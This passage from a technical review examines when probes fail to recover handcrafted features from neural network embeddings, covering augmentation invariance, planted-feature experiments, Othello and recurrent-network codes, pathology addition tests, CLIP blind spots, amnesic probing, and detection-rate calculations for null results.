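The simple account doesn't explain why adding both augmentations lowered the tempo score only to 65.1%, when adding speed changes alone halved it. Guinot and colleagues suggest that the encoder may overfit to pitch shifts, which are easier to identify than speed changes in three-second clips, but they did not test this.

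One experiment tested whether features were recovered poorly because the encoder heard altered audio or because it was trained to treat altered copies as the same. The encoder had extra output layers, including one trained to match only copies without a pitch shift and another trained to match only copies without a speed change. It scored 44.2% for key, compared with 15.1% for an encoder with the same extra layers and the ordinary objective. Both encoders were trained on audio with pitch shifts and speed changes, so the difference must come from how a match was defined.

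*Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) varied the strength of colour changes during training and estimated the mutual information between the embeddings and a handcrafted feature, each image's colour histogram. Stronger colour changes left less colour information in the embeddings. Engineers accept this loss because stronger changes help with recognising objects. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced the contrastive method SimCLR, they substantially improved classification from the embeddings.

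Two studies switched augmentations on and off but measured only task performance. In *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026), removing random rotations slightly improved radio galaxy classification. The researchers suggest that ignoring rotation hides useful directional cues, but they didn't probe the embeddings for orientation. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) added augmentations one at a time. The first few usually helped, but a single addition could worsen results on one or more evaluations, and no combination was best on all of them.

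### What finished image encoders retain

In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained encoders by altering images in 30 ways and training a probe to identify the alteration from the embedding. Three of the encoders had the same architecture and were trained on the same 300 million images. The probe was 97.7% accurate with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, 93.1% with SimCLR, and 98.3% with CAN, which combines the two methods.

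SimCLR's extra errors came mostly from changes in hue, brightness and saturation. The probe labelled 45% of images with one large hue shift as unaltered. SimCLR did about as well as the other two encoders on blurring, even though blur was one of its training augmentations. So training with an augmentation doesn't guarantee that the encoder loses the corresponding feature.

The choice of layer also matters. SimCLR applies its contrastive loss to the output of a projection layer, while most users take their embeddings from the layer before it. A linear probe identified 88.2% of alterations from the earlier layer but only 72.2% from the projection. The projection's smaller size (128 numbers instead of 1,024) doesn't explain the difference, because a probe that first reduced the earlier layer to 128 numbers reached 90.7%, compared with 75.8% for a probe of the same hidden width on the projection.

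*The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) found that contrastive encoders relied more on colour, and contained less information about shape, than encoders trained on labels. This is compatible with the augmentation experiments, because training with colour changes can reduce the colour information in a contrastive encoder and still leave more of it than training on labels does.

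Labels also leave much of an embedding undetermined. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) added a colour histogram to a classifier's embedding while keeping every prediction the same. On one dataset, this raised the embedding's sensitivity to colour changes by 0.154, while adding a histogram of edges raised it by only 0.002. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore differ in how well a probe recovers colour.

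Encoders trained to reproduce their input have a different bias, towards whatever varies most. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) filtered small photographs to keep only the directions of greatest pixel variance, which accounted for 90% of the total variance. A classifier trained on these images reached 45% accuracy, compared with 55% for one trained on images that kept only the directions of least variance, which accounted for 20%. Networks trained to reproduce images learned the high-variance directions first. This supports the explanation given earlier for weakly encoded brain rhythms in EEG models, though Balestriero and LeCun studied object classes rather than handcrafted features.

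### Planting an easy and a hard feature

Real features differ in both difficulty and usefulness, so their scores don't show which of the two matters. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, controlled both with artificial data. Each of their 100,000 images had one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Linear classifiers could recover all three features even from untrained networks, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest.

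Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images where two features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers, the less favoured feature was harder to recover after training than before. A feature can therefore predict the label perfectly and still be recovered poorly.

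In another experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 bits. The easy feature was linear in its bits. The hard feature depended on whether a sum of bits was odd or even, so no single bit gave any information about it. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that matched only 80% of the time. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Probes could still recover individual input bits with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature without computing it.

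Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed this competition by training a network to predict both features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs. They then predicted the last hidden layer from the features, the same direction of regression as in Shen and colleagues' encoding probe. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the layer's variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

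Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest seems to come from the number of ways to compute a nonlinear feature. For example, a network can determine whether exactly one of two bits is 1 by checking that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for each of the two possible cases separately. These methods produce different intermediate values, which account for some of the variance but don't match the final feature. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by every combination of the four relevant bits.

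Rarer features also explained less variance. Those present in 10% of examples explained less than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly. But difficulty doesn't always predict which feature explains the most variance. In networks trained to report colour, texture and shape, colour explained the most in a standard convolutional network, while shape explained the most in ResNets, which add connections that skip layers. Colour was the easiest feature to learn in both. The ResNets' bias towards shape reversed in a task with several objects per image.

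### What a small share of variance does to a probe

The network's final layer is linear and read the hard feature perfectly, so a linear probe could do the same. But the ridge penalty and compression both make low-variance features harder to recover.

To see how much the penalty matters, suppose the easy and hard features occupy separate directions with 50% and 5% of an embedding's variance, without noise, and the total variance is 1. If a direction has variance $v$, a ridge probe with $n$ fitting examples and penalty $\lambda$ scores

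$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{\lambda}{nv + \lambda}\right)^2 .$$

With 1,000 examples and a penalty of 100, the easy feature scores 0.97 and the hard one 0.56. With a penalty of 1, both score above 0.99. Rescaling each coordinate may not remove the difference, because even the units that encoded the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one.

Compression can hide a feature completely. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard feature. The compression that Treis and colleagues applied to their cell embeddings could have hidden shape in the same way.

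The imbalance can also distort comparisons of whole embeddings. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by which inputs each one represented similarly. Two networks that computed the same pair of hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Some of the large reconstruction errors between models of atoms could therefore arise because the models encode the same difficult property differently.

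The planted-feature experiments make it plausible that pitch, autocorrelation and cell shape score poorly because they are hard to compute, but they don't establish it. The networks in those experiments had to output the hard feature, so it was certainly present, whereas nothing forced the audited encoders to compute pitch or shape, so those features may simply be absent.

### Othello: a linear code for a different target

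Researchers can also test probes on networks whose behaviour shows that they track something specific, such as the Othello network mentioned earlier. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this language model on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, but only 0.01% of the moves it predicted were illegal, which it could hardly have achieved without tracking the pieces.

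Linear probes suggested otherwise, classifying each square as black, white or empty with at most 79.6% accuracy, compared with about 73% for an untrained network. About 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that detected only which squares were occupied and assigned their colours at random would score nearly as high, at 0.53 + 0.47/2, or about 77%.

A probe with one hidden layer reached 98.3% accuracy on the trained network but stayed near 75% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues therefore concluded that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that the model encodes "mine" and "yours" linearly, and a linear probe recovered these labels with 99.6% accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy for the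 same labels.

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses this code. When they added a probe's direction to the model's internal vectors to change a piece's owner, the model's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors per position when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

An audit of handcrafted features could also use the wrong target if an encoder represents a feature relative to something else. For example, the middle layers of Tanibata and colleagues' speech encoders may represent pitch relative to the speaker's median.

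### Sequences stored by magnitude

In the Othello model, either a nonlinear probe or a better target solved the problem. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that neither linear nor ordinary nonlinear probes could decode. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks, with vectors of 48 and 64 numbers, repeated 95% and 97% of sequences perfectly, so the final vector must contain nearly every symbol and its position.

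The small networks add the symbols together at different scales, like the digits of a decimal number. For example, a network might store the digits 4, 7 and 2 as 4.72. If all digits are equally likely, a linear probe on this number scores an R² of 0.99 for the first digit, 0.01 for the second and 0.0001 for the third, although the number determines all three exactly. A small nonlinear probe would also do poorly, because the third digit runs from 0 to 9 a hundred times as the number rises from 0 to 9.99. The digits are easy to read in order, by taking the first digit, subtracting it, multiplying by ten and repeating.

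Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern in the 64-number networks. Linear and neural probes that predicted all the positions at once failed, while probes that decoded one symbol, removed it and moved on to the next succeeded. They also edited the vectors to change chosen symbols. The table shows how often the network then produced exactly the intended sequence, under three assumptions about how the vectors encode the sequence.

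| Assumed code | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A different magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Only the magnitude-based edits worked in the two smallest networks. The same search for directions succeeded in equally small networks that didn't receive their own previous output as input, so small vector size alone doesn't explain why the linear edits failed. In the largest networks all three kinds of edit worked, so a successful magnitude-based edit isn't enough to identify the code.

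This example is a reason to be cautious about negative results from standard nonlinear probes, such as the small network that Nolasco and colleagues used for animal sounds. But the example comes from small networks on an artificial task, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers or encoders of natural data use similar codes.

### Which causes researchers have demonstrated

Each cause in the table has produced a low score or a weak representation in at least one controlled setting. The link between each cause and the result of a particular audit is still only a proposal, except for loudness, where the encoders' design confirms it.

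| Cause | Where researchers demonstrated it | Would a better probe help? | Audit result it might explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training treats altered copies as the same | Key and tempo in music, colour in images | Partly | Cell shape, if the encoders learned to ignore differences between cells with the same treatment |
| The encoder normalises its input | Loudness, by calculation | No | Loudness in wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM-Large |
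| An easier feature also predicts the label | Artificial images and lists of bits | Little, in the bit experiment | Motion features in the activity-recognition network |
| The feature occupies little variance | Small networks with planted features | Yes, with a weaker penalty or no compression | Cell shape after compression |
| Reconstruction favours the largest components | Order of learning in image networks | Unknown | Brain rhythms in EEG models |
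| The target doesn't match the network's code | Piece colours in Othello | Yes, as would a better target | Absolute pitch in the middle layers of speech encoders |
| The network stores values by magnitude | Small recurrent networks | Only one that decodes step by step | None so far |

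## Interventions and behaviour: whether a blind spot matters

A feature that a probe recovers poorly matters in practice only if some task depends on it, and reconstruction scores don't measure that dependence. On the RxRx3-core cell images, for example, the encoder whose embeddings best predicted cell measurements was the worst at matching replicates. To find out whether a gap matters, researchers have to change something and measure the effect on a task. They can add the missing feature to the embedding, use the embedding as input to a different model, or erase a feature the embedding already encodes.

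### The addition test

In an addition test, researchers train one predictor on the embedding alone and another on the embedding combined with the handcrafted features. If the second predictor does better on held-out data, the features supplied information that the first could not extract from the embedding.

For linear regression, the gain depends directly on the reconstruction gap. Suppose the task is to predict $y = \beta z + e$, where $z$ is the feature and $e$ is uncorrelated with the part of $z$ that a linear probe misses. Let $R_z^2$ be the score of the best linear probe for $z$. With unlimited data, adding $z$ to the embedding raises the R² for $y$ by

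$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}\,(1 - R_z^2).$$

The fraction measures how much the task depends on the feature, and the bracketed term is the reconstruction gap. If the fraction were 0.10 for pitch and the probe recovered pitch with an R² of 0.33, adding pitch would raise the task's R² by 0.067. If the task didn't depend on pitch, adding it would not raise the task's R², even with the same gap.

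A gain doesn't prove that the embedding lacks the feature. The embedding may encode it nonlinearly, as in the earlier example where the feature was $h^2$. A ready-made feature can also help because the predictor has too few examples to learn to extract it from the embedding.

A null result is even harder to interpret. According to the formula, adding a feature doesn't help if the embedding already supplies it or if the task doesn't need it. The embedding may also contain a substitute. If an encoder ignored pitch but its embeddings identified every bird species by rhythm, adding pitch wouldn't improve species recognition. In a small dataset, fitting error can hide a real gain. A null result therefore shows at most that the feature adds nothing for that task and predictor. To show that the embedding encodes the feature, researchers still need to probe for it.

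### Addition tests in pathology

Pathology encoders turn images of stained tissue into embeddings. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (Ndubuisi, 2026) used these embeddings to predict the activity of four groups of genes in breast tumours. It averaged the embeddings of about 200 image tiles per patient and fitted ridge regression, holding out each fifth of the patients in turn. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured activity in 284 patients for UNI2, the best of eleven encoders. Tissue composition means the shares of the slide occupied by carcinoma, supporting tissue, dead tissue and other components.

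| Gene group | Composition | 54 cell-count features | Embedding | Embedding and composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor | 0.207 | 0.438 | 0.487 | 0.481 |
| Cell proliferation | 0.229 | 0.427 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| Basal | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.493 | 0.497 |
| Immune | 0.082 | 0.518 | 0.561 | 0.562 |

Adding composition to the embedding changed almost nothing, and Ndubuisi concludes that the embedding already contains the information about composition. The results for the basal genes give this some support, because composition alone predicted those genes nearly as well as the embedding did, yet adding it hardly helped. The results for the immune genes are not evidence for it, because composition barely predicted those genes and would have added little whether or not the embedding encoded it.

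Another of Ndubuisi's analyses provides more direct evidence. One principal component of the embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the area of carcinoma, but more than half of the significant correlations in that analysis disappeared after Ndubuisi controlled for the scanner's resolution.

For every gene group, the correlations for the 54 cell-count features were 0.043 to 0.085 lower than those for the embedding. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, and Ndubuisi reports no paired test of these differences, so the embedding's advantage is uncertain. It also depends on the encoder: in an earlier version of the analysis that used CONCH, the cell counts predicted immune activity better than the embedding did (0.518 to 0.470).

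The cell counts and the embedding can have similar scores even if they contain different information. Suppose gene activity is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance. If the embedding captures one part and the cell counts capture the other, each has an R² of 0.5 alone, and together they reach 1. If both capture the same part, joining them leaves R² at 0.5. Ndubuisi joined the embedding only with composition, not with the cell counts, so the benchmark can't distinguish these cases.

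Shahid and AlGhamdi (2026), in *Interpretable Tissue Architecture Complements Pathology Foundation Models*, joined cell-level features to embeddings. Their 139 features describe the shape of cell nuclei, the mix of cell types and the way cells cluster. They predicted from biopsy images of 1,058 patients whether a breast tumour had oestrogen or progesterone receptors. They used two encoders, CTransPath and PLIP, and four networks for combining the patches of an image. The joined version had the higher AUC (the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one) in all 16 comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points.

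These wins are weaker evidence than they seem. Shahid and AlGhamdi divided the features into nine groups, tried all 511 combinations of groups in each comparison, and reported the one with the highest AUC on the held-out folds. The embedding alone had only one configuration to score. If no combination helped, and the 511 differences from the embedding's score were independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best combination would still show a gain of about 1.5 points. The combinations overlap, so the bias is probably smaller, but it could account for many of the gains. Shahid and AlGhamdi call their results exploratory for this reason. Reporting the score with all nine groups would avoid the problem.

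They also classified lung images from 45 patients, using CTransPath. The table gives the AUC.

| Task | Embedding | Handcrafted features | Best joined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma or normal tissue | 0.856 | 0.981 | 0.923 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma or normal tissue | 0.943 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma | 0.714 | 0.716 | 0.797 |
| All three classes | 0.813 | 0.847 | 0.844 |

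The handcrafted features were better at telling cancer from normal tissue alone than when joined with the embedding. This drop suggests fitting error, as with the joined embeddings of animal sounds, and such error may also explain part of the embedding's own low score. Only the comparison of the two cancers shows the pattern expected if the two sources hold complementary information, with scores of about 0.71 for each alone and 0.80 for both. Even that gain is uncertain, because the standard deviation between folds was 0.075 for the joined version and 0.117 for the embedding alone.

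Neither study reports how well a probe recovers the handcrafted features from the embeddings. Researchers could test whether poor reconstruction predicts failure by comparing each feature's reconstruction gap with the gain from adding only that feature.

### Image pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for blind spots in CLIP without choosing features in advance. CLIP is an image encoder and a text encoder trained together to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Many models that answer questions about images use CLIP's image encoder.

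The MMVP benchmark has 150 pairs of images and 300 questions. To build it, researchers searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They then identified visible differences that CLIP seemed to miss and wrote a question about each image, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model scores only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly, so guessing gives 25%.

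People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would mean getting about 92% of pairs right if their errors were independent. GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, but GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. The other models, including LLaVA-1.5, scored below 25%. These scores are for models from 2023, not current ones.

Tong and colleagues attribute the failures to CLIP. They sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation and counting. CLIP's accuracy across these patterns correlated above 0.7 with LLaVA-1.5's and with InstructBLIP's, and both models use CLIP's image encoder. But some patterns may be harder for any model, which would produce a correlation even if CLIP's embeddings contained the answers.

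High similarity between two embeddings doesn't show that they lack the information that distinguishes the images. *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024), a reply to Tong and colleagues, gives the example of the vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), which have a cosine similarity of 0.989. A linear probe that subtracts the third coordinate from the first returns −2 for one vector and 2 for the other. Truong also found a mismatch between what a probe can extract and which vectors lie close together.

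Li, Koh and Du tested CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of photographs that differ only in the position of an object, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. In one set of left-right pairs, CLIP's embeddings had an average similarity above 0.99. When CLIP had to choose between two captions for each image, it got both images right in only 1.9% of pairs. In about 94% of pairs, it chose the same caption for both images. LLaVA-1.5, which passes the output of the same frozen encoder to a language model, got 98.1% of pairs right.

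Differences in training data or language ability don't seem to explain this result. Li, Koh and Du fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA's training data, and in some runs also replaced its text encoder with a stronger language model. With the image encoder frozen, CLIP stayed near chance at choosing a caption for a single image. They therefore attribute the failure to how CLIP compares an image with text, which is by reducing the comparison to one similarity score.

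Their reply is convincing for the encoder as a whole but less so for the embedding that Tong and colleagues measured. CLIP's similarity score uses one pooled vector per image, while LLaVA receives a separate vector for each patch. Pooling may have removed the information about left and right or made it harder to use, and LLaVA's success doesn't rule this out. A linear probe that could tell left from right using the pooled vectors would show that the information survived pooling.

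The pooled vectors contain some of the detail that MMVP tests. Li, Koh and Du checked whether a model favoured the correct caption more strongly for the image it described than for the other image in the pair, even if the model chose the same caption for both. Guessing gives 50% on this easier test. CLIP scored 64.0%, about 3.4 standard errors above chance for 150 pairs, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 73.3%. Under MMVP's original scoring rule, LLaVA-1.5 solved only 25.3% of pairs, so it often received relevant information but didn't base its answer on it.

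A gain from adding a second encoder isn't enough to show that information was missing from the first. When Tong and colleagues gave LLaVA DINOv2's vectors as well as CLIP's, the combined model solved 31.3% of pairs. Li, Koh and Du reached the same 31.3% with CLIP alone. They changed only how LLaVA chose its words, giving more weight to the difference that the image made to each word's probability.

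### Finger angles that a probe can read

Shkolnikov (2026) found a similar mismatch between embeddings and answers for a continuous measurement. The task was to estimate how far each finger was bent in a photograph of a hand, averaged over the finger's joints. Shkolnikov fitted linear probes on 6,400 images and tested them on 1,600 others. The probe on the image encoder SigLIP 2 had an average error of 6.1°. Without further training, the best text answers came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, and had an average error of 20.0° even after three worked examples. Gemma 3's text answers had an average error of 6.5° after Shkolnikov fine-tuned it on 2,000 images with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

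These figures come from three different models, but the pattern also holds within Qwen. Its error in estimating the fingers' angles was 7.3° with a linear probe on its embeddings, 20.0° in text and 7.5° in text after fine-tuning. The embeddings therefore contained information about the angles that the model's text answers did not reflect before fine-tuning.

The size of the difference is misleading, though. The standard deviation of the angle was between 13.0° and 16.2° for four of the fingers and 4.9° for the thumb. If the angles are roughly normally distributed, always guessing each finger's average would give an error of about 10°. Qwen's text answers were about twice as far off, which suggests that the model used the wrong scale or a different definition of the angle. The probe learned the scale and the definition from 6,400 labelled images, whereas the untuned model saw only three examples.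 The correlation between the text answers and the true angles would show how much of the error came from scale. Fine-tuning could have corrected the scale as well as the model's use of the image, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed to the error.

The 6.1° result also leaves a substantial reconstruction gap, because SigLIP 2's average R² was only 0.56. For the thumb it was 0.20, partly because the thumb's angle varied little. Shkolnikov chose the layer and the probe's settings using the test images, but nested cross-validation, which chooses them on separate data, gave almost the same R².

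Results from different layers suggest why the text answers failed. In the original Gemma 3, a linear probe's R² fell from 0.505 at the language model's first layer to 0.181 at its last, so the angles became harder to read on the way to the output. Fine-tuning preserved more of them, raising the last layer's score to 0.283. Yet the fine-tuned model's text answers had an R² of 0.400, higher than the linear probe's score at the last layer. Shkolnikov averaged that layer's vectors over all positions before probing, so the probe may have missed information that the model could use.

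### Erasing what a probe can recover

The EEG audit tested whether a model used a feature by erasing it from the embedding in a single step. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used a repeated erasure procedure on the language model BERT.

They first fitted a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's vectors. If $W$ is the matrix of the classifier's weights and $W^{+}$ its pseudo-inverse, they replaced each vector $h$ by

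$$h' = (I - W^{+}W)\,h .$$

Since $Wh' = 0$, the classifier's weights give the same result for every word. But a new classifier can often predict the property from other directions, so they kept fitting new classifiers and removing their directions until a new one was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited vectors to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

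As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results when the word BERT had to predict was included in its input. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
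| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. Probes recovered them far better than guessing, yet erasing them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one. Erasing them did have a small effect when BERT predicted hidden words, the task it was trained on. Erasing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 1.1 points more, respectively, than removing random directions did.

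Part-of-speech information clearly matters to the output, because erasing it did much more damage than removing dimensions at random. The evidence is weak for grammatical relations, because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored most or all of the lost accuracy for every property except grammatical relations, where accuracy reached only 73.8%. Erasing grammatical relations had therefore removed other information too.

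Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of erasure (about 0.09 in magnitude). They conclude that how easily a property can be decoded doesn't indicate how important it is to the task. The phrase boundaries support this conclusion better than the correlation does, because the correlation depends heavily on how the two quantities are measured. Raw probe accuracy makes named entities look like the easiest property, but always guessing the most common label already gives 86.1%. Using the improvement over that guess raises the correlation with lost word accuracy to 0.77. Keeping raw probe accuracy but subtracting the damage caused by random removal from the effect of erasure gives 0.58. With only six properties, none of these values differs reliably from zero.

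Erasure can't test an apparent blind spot directly, because a failed probe provides no directions to remove. Elazar and colleagues argue that a model can't use a property that a probe predicts no better than chance, but this is true only if the probe can decode every form of encoding that the model can use. The small recurrent networks that stored symbols by magnitude could repeat sequences that linear and ordinary nonlinear probes couldn't decode. Researchers can instead change a poorly recovered feature in the input while keeping everything else the same. If the model's output changes, the model must encode the feature in some form, however low the probe's score.

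## When a failed reconstruction is evidence of absence

A failed probe is evidence that an embedding lacks a feature only if the audit would probably have found the feature had it been there. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the audit's detection rate, the share of encoded features it finds, and less on its false-positive rate, the share of absent features it wrongly counts as encoded.

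Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the audit, that the embedding encodes the feature. With a detection rate $d$ and a false-positive rate $a$, the probability after a failed probe is

$$P(\text{encoded} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-a)}.$$

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a model encodes a feature, and the audit's false-positive rate is 5%. If the audit detects 90% of encoded features, a failed reconstruction lowers the probability that the feature is encoded from 50% to about 10%. If it detects only 40%, the probability falls only to about 39%.

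How much a failed probe shows also depends on how likely the property was to be encoded in the first place. A language model's vectors almost certainly determine the whole prompt, so a researcher might start out 90% sure that the vectors encode some property of the text. Even if the probe detects an encoded property 90% of the time, a failure still leaves a 49% chance that the property is encoded.

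### Estimating the detection rate with planted signals

Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting a signal of known strength in the embeddings. They draw a random number $z_i$ for each recording, with mean 0 and variance 1, and add it to the embedding along a chosen direction $u$:

$$h_i' = h_i + a\, z_i\, u .$$

The original embedding knows nothing of these random numbers, so any success must come from the planted signal. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the original embeddings, the best linear probe for $z$ scores

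$$R^2 = \frac{a^2\, u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}{1 + a^2\, u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}.$$

The researchers can therefore choose $a$ to get any R² they want. For example, $a = 2/3$ along a principal direction with variance 4 gives an R² of 0.1.

They then run the whole audit on the altered embeddings, with the same splits, scaling, penalty, choice of layer and threshold. They repeat this many times with new random numbers and directions. The detection rate at that strength is the share of runs in which they count the planted feature as encoded. Runs with $a = 0$ give the false-positive rate. They can instead leave the embeddings unchanged and simulate the target. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for analysing genetic sequences, simulates labels from five real input features and checks whether the analysis finds those five.

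A test that rarely raises false alarms can still miss real signals. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) measured false alarms and detections for several tests of whether a model's internal vectors add information to its outputs. One test raised no false alarms but missed a planted signal of about 0.005 nats (a unit of information) in all 20 runs. In two settings, a linear test raised 1 and 4 false alarms per 200 runs and detected a signal of the same strength in 191 and 200 of 200 runs. Adding a condition based on a comparison with noise cut those detections to 133 and 162. With only 20 independent runs, zero detections are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%.

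Network descriptors did not clearly beat placebos at pairing networks that would respond alike, and Truong used planted signals to examine this negative result. The test reliably detected a planted signal only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the one measured in the descriptors. The negative result therefore rules out a strong signal of the planted kind but is almost no evidence against a weak one.

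The planted signal can fail to work as intended. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers removed directions that should have mattered for predicting particular concepts in Pythia language models, then checked whether their test detected the removals. It detected 100% in one layer and 7% in another. But in the second layer, 93% of the removals harmed the prediction of the concept less than they harmed other predictions. Because the control was broken in that layer, the 7% can't be used to estimate the test's sensitivity.

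A detection rate also applies only to the kind of code that was planted. The test on Cloe's artificial embeddings, for example, used only linear codes. To cover nonlinear codes, researchers can multiply the planted term by the sign of an existing coordinate, so that a linear probe can't detect it. To test the effect of pooling, they can plant the signal in the vectors for individual moments before averaging them.

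### A threshold below which a null means nothing

Sometimes theory gives the detection limit directly. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* derives one for classifiers that predict which demographic group a text refers to, when only a fraction $\alpha$ of the texts contains any clue. The derivation assumes that the embeddings of texts with a clue form two normally distributed clusters, one for each group, with the same covariance and centres $s$ standard deviations apart. Texts without a clue form a third cluster halfway between them, and their labels are random.

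The classifier's score is its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. With $n$ test texts, half from each group, chance gives the AUC a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. If the clusters overlap heavily, the best possible classifier exceeds 0.5 by about $\alpha s/(2\sqrt{\pi})$. To detect this excess with false-positive rate $\delta$ and detection rate $1-\gamma$, it must be at least $z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma}$ standard deviations, where $z_q$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. Solving for $\alpha$ gives the threshold

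$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}.$$

For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% detection rate, the two $z$ values add up to 2.49. With $s = 1$ and 300 test texts, about 29% of the texts must contain a clue for the audit to reach these rates. If the share of texts with a clue halves, the audit needs four times as many texts.

This formula gives too low a threshold when the clusters are far apart, as they were in all six language models the researchers tested, where $s$ ranged from about 8 to 40. The excess is then close to $\alpha - \alpha^2/2$ however large $s$ is. With 300 texts and the same error rates, the true threshold is about 9%, but the formula gives 3% for $s = 10$.

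The threshold comes from the full formula for the best possible AUC, which was accurate to within 0.006 on artificial data. Trained probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times the threshold because they also had to learn the right direction from limited data. In the language models, every probe had an AUC of 1.000 when all texts contained a clue. When only 30% of 300 texts contained one, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, compared with a predicted maximum of about 0.755. The models were the same in both tests, so the drop came entirely from the data.

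The researchers also ran their full procedure on pure noise. Cross-validation made the scores more variable than the theory assumes, and a nominal 5% test gave false positives 7 to 11% of the time. Multiplying the standard error by 1.4 lowered this rate to 4.1% or less, but the test then needed about twice as much data.

A null result from such an audit is meaningful if the share of texts with a clue is well above the threshold for the smallest $s$ that matters. Below the threshold, the paper's recommended verdict is "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". The formula doesn't apply directly to regression on handcrafted features, but the same dilution occurs when only some of the recordings have a feature, as with pitch.

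Trying a nonlinear probe too may add little evidence that a feature is absent. With 300 texts, the linear probe detected the signal in 69 of 72 settings, a small neural network in 53 and a kernel probe in 46. The nonlinear probes fitted more noise, so researchers need to measure each probe's detection rate separately.

### Ruling out a smallest R² of interest

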